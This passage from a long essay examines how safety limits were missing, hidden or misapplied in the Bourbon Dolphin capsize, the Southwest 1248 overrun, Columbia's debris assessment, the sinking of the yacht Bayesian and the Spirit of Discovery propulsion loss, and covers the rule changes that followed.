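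The commission calculated a GM of 0.95 m with the roll tank in use and 1.12 m without it, both several times the IMO's general minimum of 0.15 m. The vessel still failed the stability requirements in both cases, even before the crew lowered the pin. An officer who looked only at GM could easily have thought the vessel was in good condition.

The commission considered the tension and angle of the chain to be the proximate cause of the capsize. The limit curves mattered because they gave the crew no limit for either. The commission listed ten factors behind the accident, and a misleading green light is not one of them. It also said that the calculated GM would have been enough to avoid an accident in most situations.

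The crew used the software even though the classification society, Det Norske Veritas (DNV), had written that they should not do so until DNV had approved it and someone had tested it on board. DNV later found the documentation satisfactory, but could not certify that the software worked on the vessel because nobody had done the test.

### Examples that did not match the work

The stability booklet contained worked examples of anchor handling that could have filled the gap left by the limit curves. But the Official Norwegian Reports describe several ways the examples did not match what the vessel was equipped to do.

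One example allowed 300 tonnes on the winch if the pull stayed within 0.5 m of the centreline. But the chain had to be about 1.7 m off the centreline for the crew to use the shark jaws, the clamps that hold a chain while they work on it. For a pull straight down, that increases the heeling moment from 150 to 510 tonne-metres. The winch could pull 400 tonnes, and no example showed the vessel meeting the stability requirements at that load.

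The examples also assumed that the vessel would refuel every three or four days, which is often very difficult offshore. Both of the vessel's regular captains had learned to keep a lot of fuel on board to improve stability.

No rule specified what such examples had to contain, and the authorities did not have to approve each one. But the vessel had to meet an IMO resolution that called for "the worst anticipated load conditions". One of the captains, Frank Reiersen, asked the shipyard for more examples and more realistic ones. As far as the commission could establish, the discussion ended in September 2006 without a result.

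This left a lot to personal experience. The other regular captain, Hugo Hansen, used the roll reduction tank in transit but not during anchor handling. The booklet did not make clear that the tank should be empty for that work, and the company had not written the instructions that Norwegian rules required. Oddne Remøy, the captain on 12 April, was new to the vessel, and the company had not arranged for him to work alongside another captain before he took command.

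### Why 180 tonnes of pull could become 125

A vessel's bollard pull is how hard it can pull on a fixed point. The Bourbon Dolphin's certificate gave 180 tonnes of continuous pull from the main propellers alone. The plan for the rig move also required 180 tonnes, so the certified pull was just enough.

The certificate did not cover the way the vessel would be working. To hold its line against a current from the side, the vessel had to run its thrusters, propellers that push it sideways. Generators driven by the main engines powered most of the thrusters and the winches. With all of these at maximum load, only 62% of the engines' maximum performance was left for the main propellers, and the pull astern fell to as little as 125 tonnes.

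The weight of the chain and wire alone could create a tension of 160 tonnes during the operation. The commission concluded that, with the thrusters at full power on 12 April, the vessel had no realistic chance of reaching the place where it was supposed to drop the anchor.

On the previous anchor, the Olympic Hercules, a much larger vessel with a continuous pull of 250 tonnes, had drifted 730 m off its line and needed the rig's help to get back. Nobody worked out what this warning meant for the Bourbon Dolphin.

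The commission recommended that certificates give two figures, one for the main propellers alone and one for the pull left when the generators are fully loaded. The test behind the original certificate may have been accurate, but it did not include heavy use of the thrusters, and the plan left too little margin for the difference.

### The Norwegian rules that followed

Norway's maritime authority sent out its first measures in May 2007, about a month after the accident, and included them in a circular after the commission had reported. Under the circular, the Norwegian Maritime Authority requires a calculation of the greatest tension that each anchor-handling vessel can accept. The resulting heel must not exceed the smallest of three angles:

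- the angle at which the righting lever reaches half of its maximum value
- the angle at which water would reach the working deck
- 15°

A 15° limit alone would not have been enough. In the commission's calculation for 180 tonnes and a chain angle of 60°, the list was 13.9°, but the chain left almost no righting lever. The half-of-maximum rule would exclude such a case.

The calculation has to include both the downward and the sideways pull, in the most unfavourable combination. The crew gets the results as simple sketches and a table of permitted tensions and directions, displayed where the officer on watch can easily see them. The officer can then check the chain's tension and direction against the table and no longer has to convert its pull into a GM.

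Other parts of the circular deal with the remaining mismatches. Each vessel needs a curve showing how much bollard pull is available once the thrusters and winch pumps have the power they need. The instructions for roll reduction tanks must compare the same loading with and without water in the tank. Planners must calculate the expected forces and check them against the vessel's capacity, and the plan must require the crew to stop if the forces turn out higher.

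The authority also set a rule for vessels that did not yet have the new calculations. Their crews had to stop or relieve the load if the vessel heeled far enough for water to reach the working deck. If that did not reduce the heel, they had to disconnect the chain by emergency release. This limit is crude, but a crew can check it by looking at the deck.

It does assume that the release works quickly. The Bourbon Dolphin's officers believed that theirs would let the chain run out at once, but it was designed for a controlled release, and the first officer saw the wire running out at only about 12 m per minute. The circular therefore also requires crews to have information on release methods, delays and speeds.

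### Southwest 1248: a margin for less tailwind

Southwest Airlines flight 1248 landed at Chicago Midway in a snowstorm on 8 December 2005. The Boeing 737-700 ran off the end of the runway, went through two fences and hit a car on a nearby road, killing a child. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007).

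The pilots had a laptop that calculated how much runway would be left after the aircraft stopped. They entered the aircraft's weight, the weather and the reported braking action, which pilots who have just landed rate as good, fair, poor or nil. That night's reports were mixed, with good or fair braking on the first part of the runway and poor braking towards the end. The program could not accept a mixed report, so the first officer ran it once for fair and once for poor.

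The tool displayed a margin of 560 feet (about 170 m) for fair braking and 40 feet (12 m) for poor braking. The pilots were uncomfortable with the 40-foot margin, but the airline allowed a landing with any positive margin.

The tailwind was 8 knots. Southwest did not allow landings with more than 5 knots of tailwind when braking was poor. If the wind exceeded that limit, the program used the limit instead of the real wind. It still displayed "8T" for the tailwind, in white on red, and listed the wind limits at the bottom of the screen, but nothing on the screen indicated that the margin was for 5 knots.

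| Calculation | Fair braking | Poor braking |
|---|---|---|
| Margin shown to the pilots | 560 ft | 40 ft |
| Airline's data, 8-knot tailwind | 560 ft | −260 ft |
| Boeing's recommended data, 8-knot tailwind | −260 ft | −2,070 ft |

A negative figure means the aircraft would stop beyond the end of the runway. Three knots of tailwind made a difference of 300 feet. For fair braking the limit was 10 knots, so the program used the real wind. Southwest had programmed it with less cautious braking data than Boeing recommended, which also made its figure too favourable, as the last row shows.

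The pilots also misunderstood how the program treated reverse thrust, in which the engines direct air forward to slow the aircraft. The program included it in the calculation for the 737-700 but not for the airline's two older 737 models. The pilots flew all three models and thought the program never included it, so they expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred feet more than the screen showed. Until a week before the accident, the airline's operations manual had been wrong on this point in two of the three places that covered it.

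### What the aircraft needed, and the FAA's 15%

In the accident, the pilots reached full reverse thrust 18 seconds after touchdown. The four Southwest 737s that landed shortly before had reached it in 4 seconds. The NTSB named the delay as the probable cause and found that the automatic brakes, which the pilots were using for the first time, had distracted them. It listed the program's hidden assumptions among the contributing factors.

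The NTSB simulated several versions of the landing. Under the conditions of the accident, the aircraft needed 753 feet beyond the end of the runway to stop. With maximum reverse thrust from 2 seconds after touchdown until it stopped, it would have had 271 feet of runway left. But if the crew had followed Southwest's normal procedure, which reduced reverse thrust as the aircraft slowed below 80 knots, it would have gone 1,351 feet past the end. So prompt reverse thrust would have prevented the overrun only if the pilots had also kept it at maximum for longer than they normally did.

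The NTSB thought the pilots might have diverted if the screen had shown a margin for the real wind, or if they had known that the displayed margin already included reverse thrust. Company policy offered a simpler way to reach the same decision. It required pilots to use the worse rating in a mixed report, which here meant poor braking and a 5-knot limit. The pilots did not know about this policy, and three other Southwest crews had landed in similar conditions just before them.

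US rules already required airlines to allow a large margin when planning a flight. They had to multiply the landing distance measured in test flights by 1.67 for a dry runway and 1.92 for a wet or slippery one. No comparable rule applied to the calculation that pilots made on arrival, when they had the latest weather.

In June 2006, the FAA announced that it would require airlines to add at least 15% to the landing distance calculated on arrival. After considerable industry opposition, it issued the 15% margin as voluntary advice that August and said it would pursue formal rules. Southwest adopted the margin.

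The available runway was 5,826 feet long, so to leave room for the extra 15%, the calculated landing distance could have been at most 5,826 / 1.15, or about 5,066 feet. The pilots would have needed a displayed margin of at least 760 feet, and even the result for fair braking was 200 feet short of that.

But a percentage margin cannot make up for every wrong assumption. The 40-foot margin for poor braking corresponds to a landing distance of 5,786 feet. Adding 15% gives 6,654 feet, which is still less than the 7,896 feet given by Boeing's data. The FAA's original proposal dealt with this separately by requiring data at least as conservative as the manufacturer's.

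### Columbia: a model used far outside its range

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had until the shuttle's return on 1 February to decide whether the damage was dangerous. One of their tools was Crater, an equation that estimated how deeply a projectile would penetrate the tiles protecting the shuttle from the heat of re-entry.

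Crater came from work in the Apollo era on impacts by tiny meteoroids. Engineers later adapted it to shuttle tiles using tests with small projectiles. Leaving out the terms for the tile's own strength and density, it has the form

p ∝ d (L/d)^0.45 ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3)

where p is the depth of penetration, d and L are the projectile's diameter and length, and ρ is its density. V is the speed at which it hits, measured at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating.

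According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam pieces used for calibration were up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³). During the flight, engineers estimated the piece that hit Columbia at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest test piece. The board later put it at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest test piece.

The equation has no upper limit on projectile size. For projectiles of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth grows in proportion to the diameter. A piece with 640 times the volume is 8.6 times as wide, so the equation predicts a hole 8.6 times as deep. The calibration tests could not show whether tiles behave like this when hit by a block of foam the size of a small suitcase.

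Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. If that was right, hot gas could reach the shuttle's aluminium structure during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the calibration tests, and because the equation ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

Both points were true, and the engineers were right to doubt Crater's estimate, but they had no good basis for assuming that the real damage was smaller. Crater tended to overestimate the damage from small projectiles, but nobody had tested whether it would do the same for one hundreds of times larger. The dense layer would certainly resist more than the rest of the tile, but the engineers had no measurement of how well it would resist a piece this size.

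Another mismatch was that Crater dealt with tiles, while the foam had hit the leading edge of the wing, which consisted of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. The engineers had a similar model for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15°. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21°, but they judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this further extrapolation.

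Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. In a test after the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a leading-edge panel and made a hole about 40 cm across. The board found that the foam critically damaged Columbia's leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging debris damage, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now.

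Pictures of the wing from orbit could have replaced some of these assumptions with evidence, but NASA did not obtain them. In its narrative, also on Spaceflight Now, the board counted three requests for images by NASA engineers or managers and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. A believable warning from Crater might have strengthened the case for getting the pictures, even though the model was for a different part of the wing.

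The board found a similar problem elsewhere on the shuttle. Columbia had flown with bolt catchers, which are meant to contain fragments of the bolts that release the booster rockets. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from an analysis of a similar design, without testing the version that flew. When the board had a few of them tested, they lacked the required safety margin.

### Showing the assumptions

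The NTSB noted that the paper charts pilots used for landing distances had the important assumptions printed on them or on an introductory page. Southwest's program saved the pilots from reading across rows and columns, but its screen did not display those assumptions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines to make such programs display critical assumptions automatically and clearly.

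Southwest's new display showed how much reverse thrust the calculation assumed, and it no longer showed a stopping margin if the tailwind was above the limit. The second change was probably more important. The old screen had already shown the excessive tailwind in white on red, but next to it was a positive stopping margin, which seemed to show that the plane could stop in time. Without that number, the pilots would have had to deal with the wind limit.

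NASA addressed the problem with rules for the people who build and use models. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* how a team set up after the Columbia report looked for lessons that applied across the agency, which led to a common standard for modeling and simulation. The first version, issued in 2008, allowed analysts either to keep a simulation within the model's limits or to attach a warning to the results describing which limit they might have exceeded, by how much and with what consequences.

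The current version, NASA (2024), separates the assessment of a model's capability from that of its results. This is useful because a model like Crater can have a good record on small debris and still give an unreliable result for a large piece. A draft handbook, NASA (2026), adds an appendix on statements of use for models.

These remedies are easiest to build in when the program already has the information it needs. Southwest's program had the real tailwind, and Crater's users had to enter the size of the foam. In both cases, comparing the input with the valid range could have triggered a warning or withheld the result. The Bourbon Dolphin's program had no automatic reading of the chain's tension or direction, so it could not have detected on its own that the chain had moved to the other side of the stern. For a limit like that, the crew needs a reference to compare with what they see from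 the bridge, such as the table of tensions and directions that Norway now requires.

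## When nobody worked out a limit: the yacht Bayesian

The Bourbon Dolphin's software compared the vessel with limits meant for other work, but the crew of the sailing yacht Bayesian had no limit to compare with. Before dawn on 19 August 2024, the yacht lay at anchor off Porticello, Sicily, with its sails furled and its centreboard (a heavy retractable keel) raised. A gust knocked it onto its side in less than 15 seconds and it sank, killing seven of the 22 people on board, including the British technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch and his daughter.

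Nobody had ever calculated how much wind the yacht could withstand in this condition, which was how it normally lay at anchor. British investigators concluded that the crew could not have allowed for a danger nobody had identified. Experts working for Italian prosecutors reportedly think that the yacht was sound and the crew made mistakes.

### A stability booklet for sailing

The Italian yard Perini Navi built the 56-metre yacht in 2008 under the British Large Commercial Yacht Code (LY2). Like a cargo ship, the yacht had to carry an approved stability booklet. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation into the foundering of the yacht Bayesian* (2025) describes what the booklet contained.

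The yacht had righting lever curves for three loading conditions under sail, all with the centreboard down. The angles of vanishing stability, beyond which the yacht could not come back upright, were 91.4°, 92.3° and 84.3°. LY2 normally required at least 90°, but allowed less for yachts over 45 m if the parties agreed on operating criteria.

The booklet also had curves for squalls, which gave the largest steady heel at which the crew could sail without a sudden gust putting an opening under water. The yacht also had an automatic system that eased the sheets (the ropes that control the sails) when the load became too high. This detail comes from SuperyachtNews' *Bayesian crew officially exonerated*, a summary of the MAIB's final report by the Professional Yachting Association, which represents yacht crews.

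The booklet had no such curves for the "motoring condition", with no sails up and the centreboard raised. The rules did not require them. Schuler (2026), in *Bayesian Disaster Prompts Calls for Overhaul of Superyacht Safety Standards*, reports that neither LY2 nor its successor, the Red Ensign Group Yacht Code, required designers of certain single-hulled sailing yachts to check whether strong wind could knock the yachts down when they had no sails up. The officials who approved the booklet in July 2008 were checking it against LY2, so they had no reason to notice the omission.

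The people who wrote the code seem to have associated the danger of wind with sails. This is a natural assumption, because sails are large and crews usually take them down in strong wind. On a yacht with an ordinary mast, doing so probably removes most of the danger.

The approval also contained a mistake. According to Schuler, the yacht did not meet LY2's minimum downflooding angle, so water could get in at a smaller heel than the code permitted. The MAIB did not consider this a direct contributor to the accident. Somebody failed to apply an existing limit here, whereas no limit existed for wind without sails.

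### How wind heels a yacht with no sails up

Wind pushes on every part of a yacht above the water. The heeling moment is the sum, over all these parts, of

½ρV² × C × A × h

where ρ is the density of the air, V the wind speed, A the area of the part, C a coefficient for its shape and h the height at which the force acts. The moment therefore grows with the square of the wind speed. On a flat surface facing it, a wind of 8 knots presses with roughly 1 kg per square metre, 30 knots with 15 kg and 70 knots with about 80 kg. A crew that has seen its yacht lean slightly at 30 knots has not seen anything like the effect of 70.

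Bayesian's mast was narrow but 72 m tall, so the wind force on its upper part acted on a very long lever. According to SuperyachtNews, the final report attributes over 56% of the heeling moment to the mast alone and another 20% to the furled sails and standing rigging. The mast's shape also produced some lift, like a wing, and the MAIB found that this lift was greatest with the wind about 20° off the bow.

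Under sail, a crew can reduce the heeling moment by letting the sheets out. They can't do this when the sails are furled, but they can still turn the yacht towards the wind, lower the centreboard or change the loading. Each of these takes time, and somebody has to know that it is necessary.

In a steady wind, a yacht leans until the righting moment equals the heeling moment. This angle increases as the wind strengthens. But the righting moment has a maximum, and above a certain wind speed it is too small at every angle to balance the heeling moment. The yacht then keeps going over for as long as the gust lasts. It can still come back if the gust ends early enough, but once it is past the angle of vanishing stability, its own weight turns it further over even with no wind.

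### What the MAIB's interim study calculated

The MAIB commissioned the Wolfson Unit, a group of naval architects and aerodynamicists at the University of Southampton, to do the missing calculation. The wreck was still on the seabed, and the Italian criminal investigation restricted the MAIB's access to other evidence, so the first study relied on documents and an assumed loading with 10% of consumables on board. King describes this as the most onerous loading in the approved booklet, with the keel raised.

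The calculated angle of vanishing stability was 70.6°, compared with 84.3° in the booklet's light condition with the centreboard down. The loading was apparently much the same, so the centreboard probably accounts for most of the difference of nearly 14°.

The study found that a gust of between 53.2 and 63.4 knots directly from the side would be enough to knock the yacht down. The lower figure treats each part of the rig as though it stood alone in the wind, and the higher figure allows for some parts sheltering others. Press reports often give the higher figure as the threshold.

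The study also includes calculated thresholds for other wind directions. The last column below follows from the square law. If the threshold speed is higher at one angle than at another, wind at that angle has a smaller effect at equal speed, by the square of the ratio of the two threshold speeds.

| Wind direction, from the bow | Gust needed, lower estimate | Gust needed, upper estimate | Heeling effect at equal wind speed |
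|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 79.1 knots | 94.4 knots | 45% |
| 20° | 65.3 knots | 77.8 knots | 66% |
| 30° | 71.6 knots | 85.2 knots | 55% |
| 40° | 60.8 knots | 72.4 knots | 77% |
| 60° | 54.4 knots | 64.8 knots | 96% |
| 90° (beam) | 53.2 knots | 63.4 knots | 100% |

At 40°, for example, the upper estimate is 72.4 knots, and (63.4 / 72.4)² ≈ 0.77, so a wind from that direction has about 77% of the heeling effect of the same wind on the beam.

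Turning towards the wind from 90° to 60° hardly raises the threshold. Turning further, from 60° to 30°, raises it by about 20 knots on the upper estimate, but it falls again at 20°, where the lift from the mast is greatest. A captain could not have worked out this pattern from experience, and it matters because the yacht was lying with the wind about 60° off its bow.

The study also gives a limit that a crew could have read on board, a steady heel of 14.2°. The calculation assumed that gusts reach √2 times the average wind speed, which doubles the heeling moment. A gust of that strength would push a yacht already heeling at 14.2° to 36.3°, the largest angle at which the righting moment can still balance the gust, and any stronger gust would capsize it.

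### What changed in the final report

After salvors raised the wreck in June 2025, the Wolfson Unit repeated its study for what the investigators called the probable loss condition. The centreboard was up, as the first study had assumed, and Yachting World reports that the door in the side of the hull was closed.

The new figures were slightly more favourable to the yacht. According to SuperyachtNews, the angle of vanishing stability was 73°, and it would have taken a gust of 60 to 68 knots on the beam to knock the yacht over. Water would have started to come in at a heel of 47.5°. The main finding still held after the wreck was inspected, so it is considerably better supported than it was in 2025.

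MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the sailing yacht Bayesian* (2026), published on 19 November, attributes the accident to a downburst, a mass of air that falls from a thunderstorm and spreads out at the surface. In MAIB's statement the same day, *Bayesian report and safety flyer published* (2026), chief inspector Rob Loder said that calm conditions had given way to winds of at least 68 knots within 14 minutes. He said nobody had recognised the vulnerability because nobody had assessed the yacht at anchor with its sails down.

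The measured minimum of 68 knots is at the top of the range of beam winds estimated to knock the yacht down, so it is only just enough to explain the knockdown on the estimate most favourable to the yacht. The real gust may have been much stronger. For the interim report, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, found signs in satellite images of a storm that could produce surface winds above 87 knots. But the weather stations ashore may have missed such a gust, because they recorded only every five minutes or every hour and these gusts can be very local.

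### The last hours on board

The crew had moved to Porticello the evening before, partly to shelter from the forecast weather, and anchored at 21:24 in a very light wind. According to the MAIB, the captain told the crew on watch to wake him if the wind rose above 20 knots or the anchor started to drag.

This instruction was cautious in terms of force, since a 20-knot wind has a tenth of the heeling effect of a 63.4-knot wind. But it gave the captain very little time. At 03:00 the deckhand on watch noted 8 knots of wind and thought the thunderclouds were getting closer. By about 03:55 the wind had reached 30 knots, and two minutes later the anchor was dragging. The deckhand woke the captain at around 04:00.

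The chief engineer woke at about the same time and went to prepare the yacht for manoeuvring. People on board estimated that the yacht was now leaning 10° to 20° to starboard. On the interim figures, the next gust could knock it over at 14.2°, but no one on board knew that. The captain was getting ready to turn the yacht into the wind when the wind rose above 70 knots and the yacht went over, at 04:06.

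According to the interim report, there was no sign of flooding until water came over the starboard rails. Within seconds, it was pouring down the stairwells. The yacht sank about 18 minutes after the knockdown. None of the liferafts released by itself, so the chief officer had to swim to one and free it.

### Why the centreboard was up

Lowering the centreboard would have made the yacht more stable. *Bayesian, escluso l'errore di progettazione* (Lo Preiato, 2026), which draws on the newspaper Repubblica's reporting of the prosecution experts' findings, reports that the centreboard weighed more than 60 tonnes and that lowering it increased the draught from 4.05 m to 9.8 m.

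Yachting World quotes the final report's finding that the yacht tended to yaw (swing from side to side) at anchor with the centreboard down. This was uncomfortable, jerked the anchor cable and made the anchor more likely to drag, so the crew rarely lowered the board at anchor.

So in reducing a risk it knew about, the crew was increasing another that it was unaware of. A cargo officer makes a similar trade when raising GM puts more load on the lashings, but the cargo officer's manual gives a limit for the lashings.

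### What the Italian experts say

The prosecutor's office in Termini Imerese, near Palermo, appointed a team that includes an engineer, two professors of naval architecture and ship construction, a coastguard officer, a meteorologist and a computer specialist. Lo Preiato reports that the team compared the yacht's certificates with the wreck and analysed data from its hard disks. They reportedly describe Bayesian as a well-made boat that had survived ocean storms and had no critical design problems.

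The prosecutors' first conclusions became public in spring. The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors' Report Faults Bayesian's Crew for Sinking* (2026) relays the view that the weather was "little more than a squall" and that the crew underestimated it and failed to activate some safety devices properly. It also notes that the furled sails and raised centreboard reportedly complied with the stability booklet.

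The Italian experts and the MAIB give much the same account of how the yacht capsized. Terranova reports in *Bayesian, ultime notizie* that, in the Italian experts' reconstruction, very strong gusts hit the yacht from the side and heeled it past the angle at which it could recover, with the height of the mast and the position of the keel contributing. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the crew should have known to put the yacht in a different condition.

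Yachting World reports that the Italian investigation described winds of 70 knots as a squall. That speed is above the final report's entire range for wind on the beam. Whether the wind counts as a squall matters only for judging whether the crew should have expected it.

Il Giornale's *Gli inglesi* reports that the captain received two gale warnings during the night. The interim report confirms that Italian forecasters issued two, but they forecast the gale for Sardinia and Corsica. For Sicily, they mentioned only isolated thunderstorms with local gusts. Even a force 8 gale over the anchorage would have meant average winds of 34 to 40 knots. Gusts √2 times as strong would have reached at most 57 knots, which is below the final report's range. The French forecast for the area gave force 5 at most. The crew had little reason to expect 70 knots, though they had good reason to expect an unpleasant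 night.

The experts also point to the Sir Robert Baden Powell, a smaller and lighter sailing vessel anchored nearby, which survived. Comparing the two crews' actions is reasonable, and both vessels dragged their anchors at about the same speed and in the same direction before the knockdown. However, the Sir Robert Baden Powell had a different hull and rig from Bayesian, and nobody knows whether the strongest gust hit it equally hard. It also dragged about 400 m in 11 minutes with its engine running. Its survival shows that a crew could use the engine in that weather, but not that using it would have kept Bayesian upright.

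The yacht's good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Yacht's *Bayesian downfall* notes that Perini Navi built eleven sister ships that sailed around the world without significant accidents. They had two masts, the taller one 58 m high, so their record is weak evidence about a yacht with a single 72 m mast. Bayesian's own ocean storms are more relevant, but a yacht in a storm at sea may well have its centreboard down. Only a very strong wind from the side, with the centreboard up and no sails set, would have tested the missing limit, and that combination is rare.

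Prosecutors suspect three crew members of negligently causing a shipwreck and multiple deaths. They allege that the captain underestimated the weather and acted too late, that the engineer did not properly secure the engine room, and that the deckhand on watch lacked the necessary qualification and training. In Il Giornale's account, open hatches let water into the engine room, which caused a blackout and then the sinking. This part of the case fits worst with the MAIB's evidence. The hull door was closed, the generators stopped only when the yacht was already on its side, and no opening was under water at a list of 10° to 20°. Open doors and hatches could still have made the yacht sink faster.

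### The state of the proceedings

The experts were due to file their full report by the end of November 2026, and the prosecutor expected to close the investigation before Christmas. When the MAIB published its final report, prosecutors had not charged anyone, and the experts' case had reached the public only through the press. That case may therefore turn out stronger or weaker than it looks, whereas outsiders can check the MAIB's calculations.

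In London, the company that owned the yacht and its manager, Camper & Nicholsons, have asked the High Court to cap what they may have to pay. Two survivors oppose this and, according to Hindustan Times' *Superyacht that sank off Sicily was 'vulnerable' to high winds*, blame serious failures in both the design and the crew's actions. The parent company of Perini Navi, which had called the yacht unsinkable, has claimed €456 million in Italy from the yacht's owner, Lynch's widow, for damage to its business and reputation, according to Yachting World. In Britain, inquests into four of the deaths are under way, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency is also investigating, UA.News' *British investigators find Bayesian yacht vulnerable to strong winds* reports.

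The yachting association went further than the MAIB when it used the word "exonerated". The MAIB does not determine liability, and under British regulations its report is inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless the chief inspector or a court decides otherwise. It can find that the crew did not know about the vulnerability without finding that they did everything right.

### Whether seamanship can replace a limit

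A good crew can do much in bad weather without a calculated limit. It can keep a competent watch, call the captain early, shut doors and hatches, start the engines and turn the bow into the wind. A court can fairly ask whether Bayesian's crew did these things in time.

The interim timeline leaves some room for criticism. The deckhand filmed the approaching storm at about 03:55 and then closed hatches before waking the captain. In the SuperyachtNews summary, the deckhand closed the hatches about ten minutes earlier and went to the captain as soon as the wind reached 30 knots. On either account, calling the captain earlier would have gained a few minutes, or more if the deckhand had called when the lightning was approaching. The interim figures suggest that the yacht might have survived a gust of a little over 70 knots with its bow held 30° from the wind, but it is unclear whether the engines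 could have held it there.

Experience is less useful for deciding how urgent a precaution is, or which of two precautions should come first. Sailors know that lowering the keel makes a yacht stiffer, but Bayesian's crew also knew that it would make the anchor more likely to drag, possibly onto the shore or another vessel. To decide that lowering the keel was worth that risk, they would have needed some idea of the wind speed at which knockdown became the greater danger. Without one, a cautious crew could have chosen either to lower the keel or to leave it raised.

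Hindustan Times reports that the crew had not trained for a knockdown because they did not know that one could happen at anchor. If they had known, they might have woken the guests at the first lightning and moved them up from the lower deck. This would have seemed excessive to a crew that thought the main danger was a dragging anchor.

It is fair in principle, but demanding, to expect a careful captain to notice that the booklet had no page for a yacht at anchor and ask for one. Officials had approved the booklet, and it was meant to give the captain the information needed to keep the yacht stable. A captain could easily take the absence of a limit to mean that none was necessary. Asking might not have helped either, as Frank Reiersen found on the Bourbon Dolphin.

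The builder and the regulators were in a much better position than the crew to work out a limit. The Wolfson Unit first built a model that reproduced the information in the approved booklet, then changed the loading and raised the centreboard. Most of the information it needed was therefore available in 2008, and the additional wind calculation was work for a specialist rather than a captain at anchor. It seems reasonable to hold a crew responsible for taking the precautions that its knowledge supported, and to hold those who design and approve a vessel responsible for assessing the ordinary ways of using it. A court could find failures by both groups.

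### Recommendations and possible rule changes

The MAIB recommended that the Red Ensign Group, which brings together the British shipping registries, study the vulnerability of the single-hulled sailing yachts its code covers and amend the code according to the results. The association's summary says the MAIB recommended making the assessments mandatory, but Schuler makes clear that the study comes first. Until the code changes, a new yacht can comply without anyone calculating whether it can withstand a strong wind with its sails down.

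Other recommendations would help a crew that meets such a wind anyway:

- Liferafts on yachts that could be knocked down should float free, inflate and separate from the yacht as it sinks. Bayesian's complied with the rules of the time, but their stowage trapped them.
- The Maritime and Coastguard Agency should review what yacht officers learn about thunderstorms, downbursts and extreme gusts.
- The Met Office should ask the World Meteorological Organization to consider how forecasters treat rare but catastrophic weather, a problem closely related to how much margin to keep for forecast error.
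- The publishers of the Admiralty nautical books should update their guidance.

The MAIB has also written a safety flyer for owners and crews of existing yachts, and its investigators have prepared a paper for the IMO.

Schuler reports that the MAIB also wants better stability information and guidance for crews preparing for extreme weather, under way and at anchor. A maximum gust speed would help a crew decide in the evening where to anchor and whether to lower the centreboard. It would be less useful once a storm arrived, because by the time the wind instrument showed 68 knots, Bayesian had less than 15 seconds left. A maximum steady heel, like the one the booklet already gave for sailing, would have been easier to use. Based on the interim figures, it would have been about 14°, and the yacht may have been leaning that far about six minutes before the knockdown.

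## When the limiting quantity cannot be read in time

A heel limit would have been useful on Bayesian because a crew can see how far a yacht is leaning. Other limits depend on things that nobody on board can see, such as whether a propeller is about to come out of the water or how much strength a damaged hull has left. There are three ways in which a quantity can be unreadable:

- No sensor: no instrument measures it.
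- Delayed value: a computer or instrument provides the value too late for the operator to act on it.
- No validated threshold: the operator has a reading, but nobody has tested which readings are dangerous.

A new instrument can supply a missing measurement and a faster computer can shorten a delay, but finding a threshold requires testing the thing being measured, if necessary until it fails.

### Spirit of Discovery: propellers out of the water

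On 4 November 2023, the cruise ship Spirit of Discovery was crossing the Bay of Biscay in a storm with 943 passengers, whose average age was almost 79. Shortly after 12:30 it lost propulsion and began to roll more violently. MAIB's *Report on the investigation into the loss of propulsion in heavy weather* (2026) records 115 injured passengers, one of whom later died.

Two pods under the stern, each with an electric motor and a propeller, drive the ship and also steer it. The MAIB reconstructed how they failed:

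1. The ship pitched in waves of 8 to 9 m, and its propellers almost certainly came out of the water.
2. With much less resistance, the motors sped up faster than the control system could slow them down.
3. At 132 revolutions per minute, 110% of the maximum rated speed, the system cut the power to protect the motor.
4. A sensor in each pod had already detected liquid, so the system also turned the stopped pod sideways, braked the shaft and inflated a seal to keep seawater out. The crew could not override this.
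5. The ship lost speed and steering and swung almost side-on to the waves. Its stabiliser fins, which reduce rolling, retracted automatically when the crew used the bow thrusters.

The second pod shut down about six minutes after the first. The pods shut down another eight times before the next morning.

A propeller starts to come out of the water when

z − η > d

where z is how far the stern has risen, η is the height of the water surface at the stern above its calm level, and d is the depth of the top of the propeller in calm water. The ship is 237 m long, so if it pitches by 4° about its middle, the stern rises by roughly 118 × sin 4°, or 8 m. Whether the propeller comes out then depends on whether a crest or a trough is passing. The crew had no instrument that measured this.

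### The motion limits for the ship

SOLAS requires a ship's main engines to work at up to 22.5° of roll and 7.5° of pitch, and Siemens Energy, which made the pods, gave them the same limits. The MAIB worked out from video and engineering data that the ship had rolled no more than about 13° and pitched no more than about 4°. The ship therefore lost propulsion ten times while well within its design limits. Siemens Energy had assessed the pods on their own, but nobody had fully evaluated how they would perform on this ship.

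The ship's safety management system gave the crew no maximum roll or pitch. It defined adverse weather only as wind above force 7 or a significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves) above 4 m. Some other cruise operators require their crews to report any heel above 5°.

The shipyard, Meyer Werft, had supplied a poster showing the ship's predicted behaviour in waves of up to 7.5 m. According to the poster, waves of that height from behind would not affect the ship if it stayed above 9 knots. The captain relied on this when planning the crossing, but the poster did not cover the risk of the propellers coming out of the water.

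Both pods had already shut down in February 2023, in 12 m waves off Norway. Siemens Energy had replied that this protected the motors and warned that it could happen again in heavy weather. Those waves came from ahead, and the MAIB thought the crew probably did not know that the same could happen with waves from behind.

### What an inclinometer would have shown

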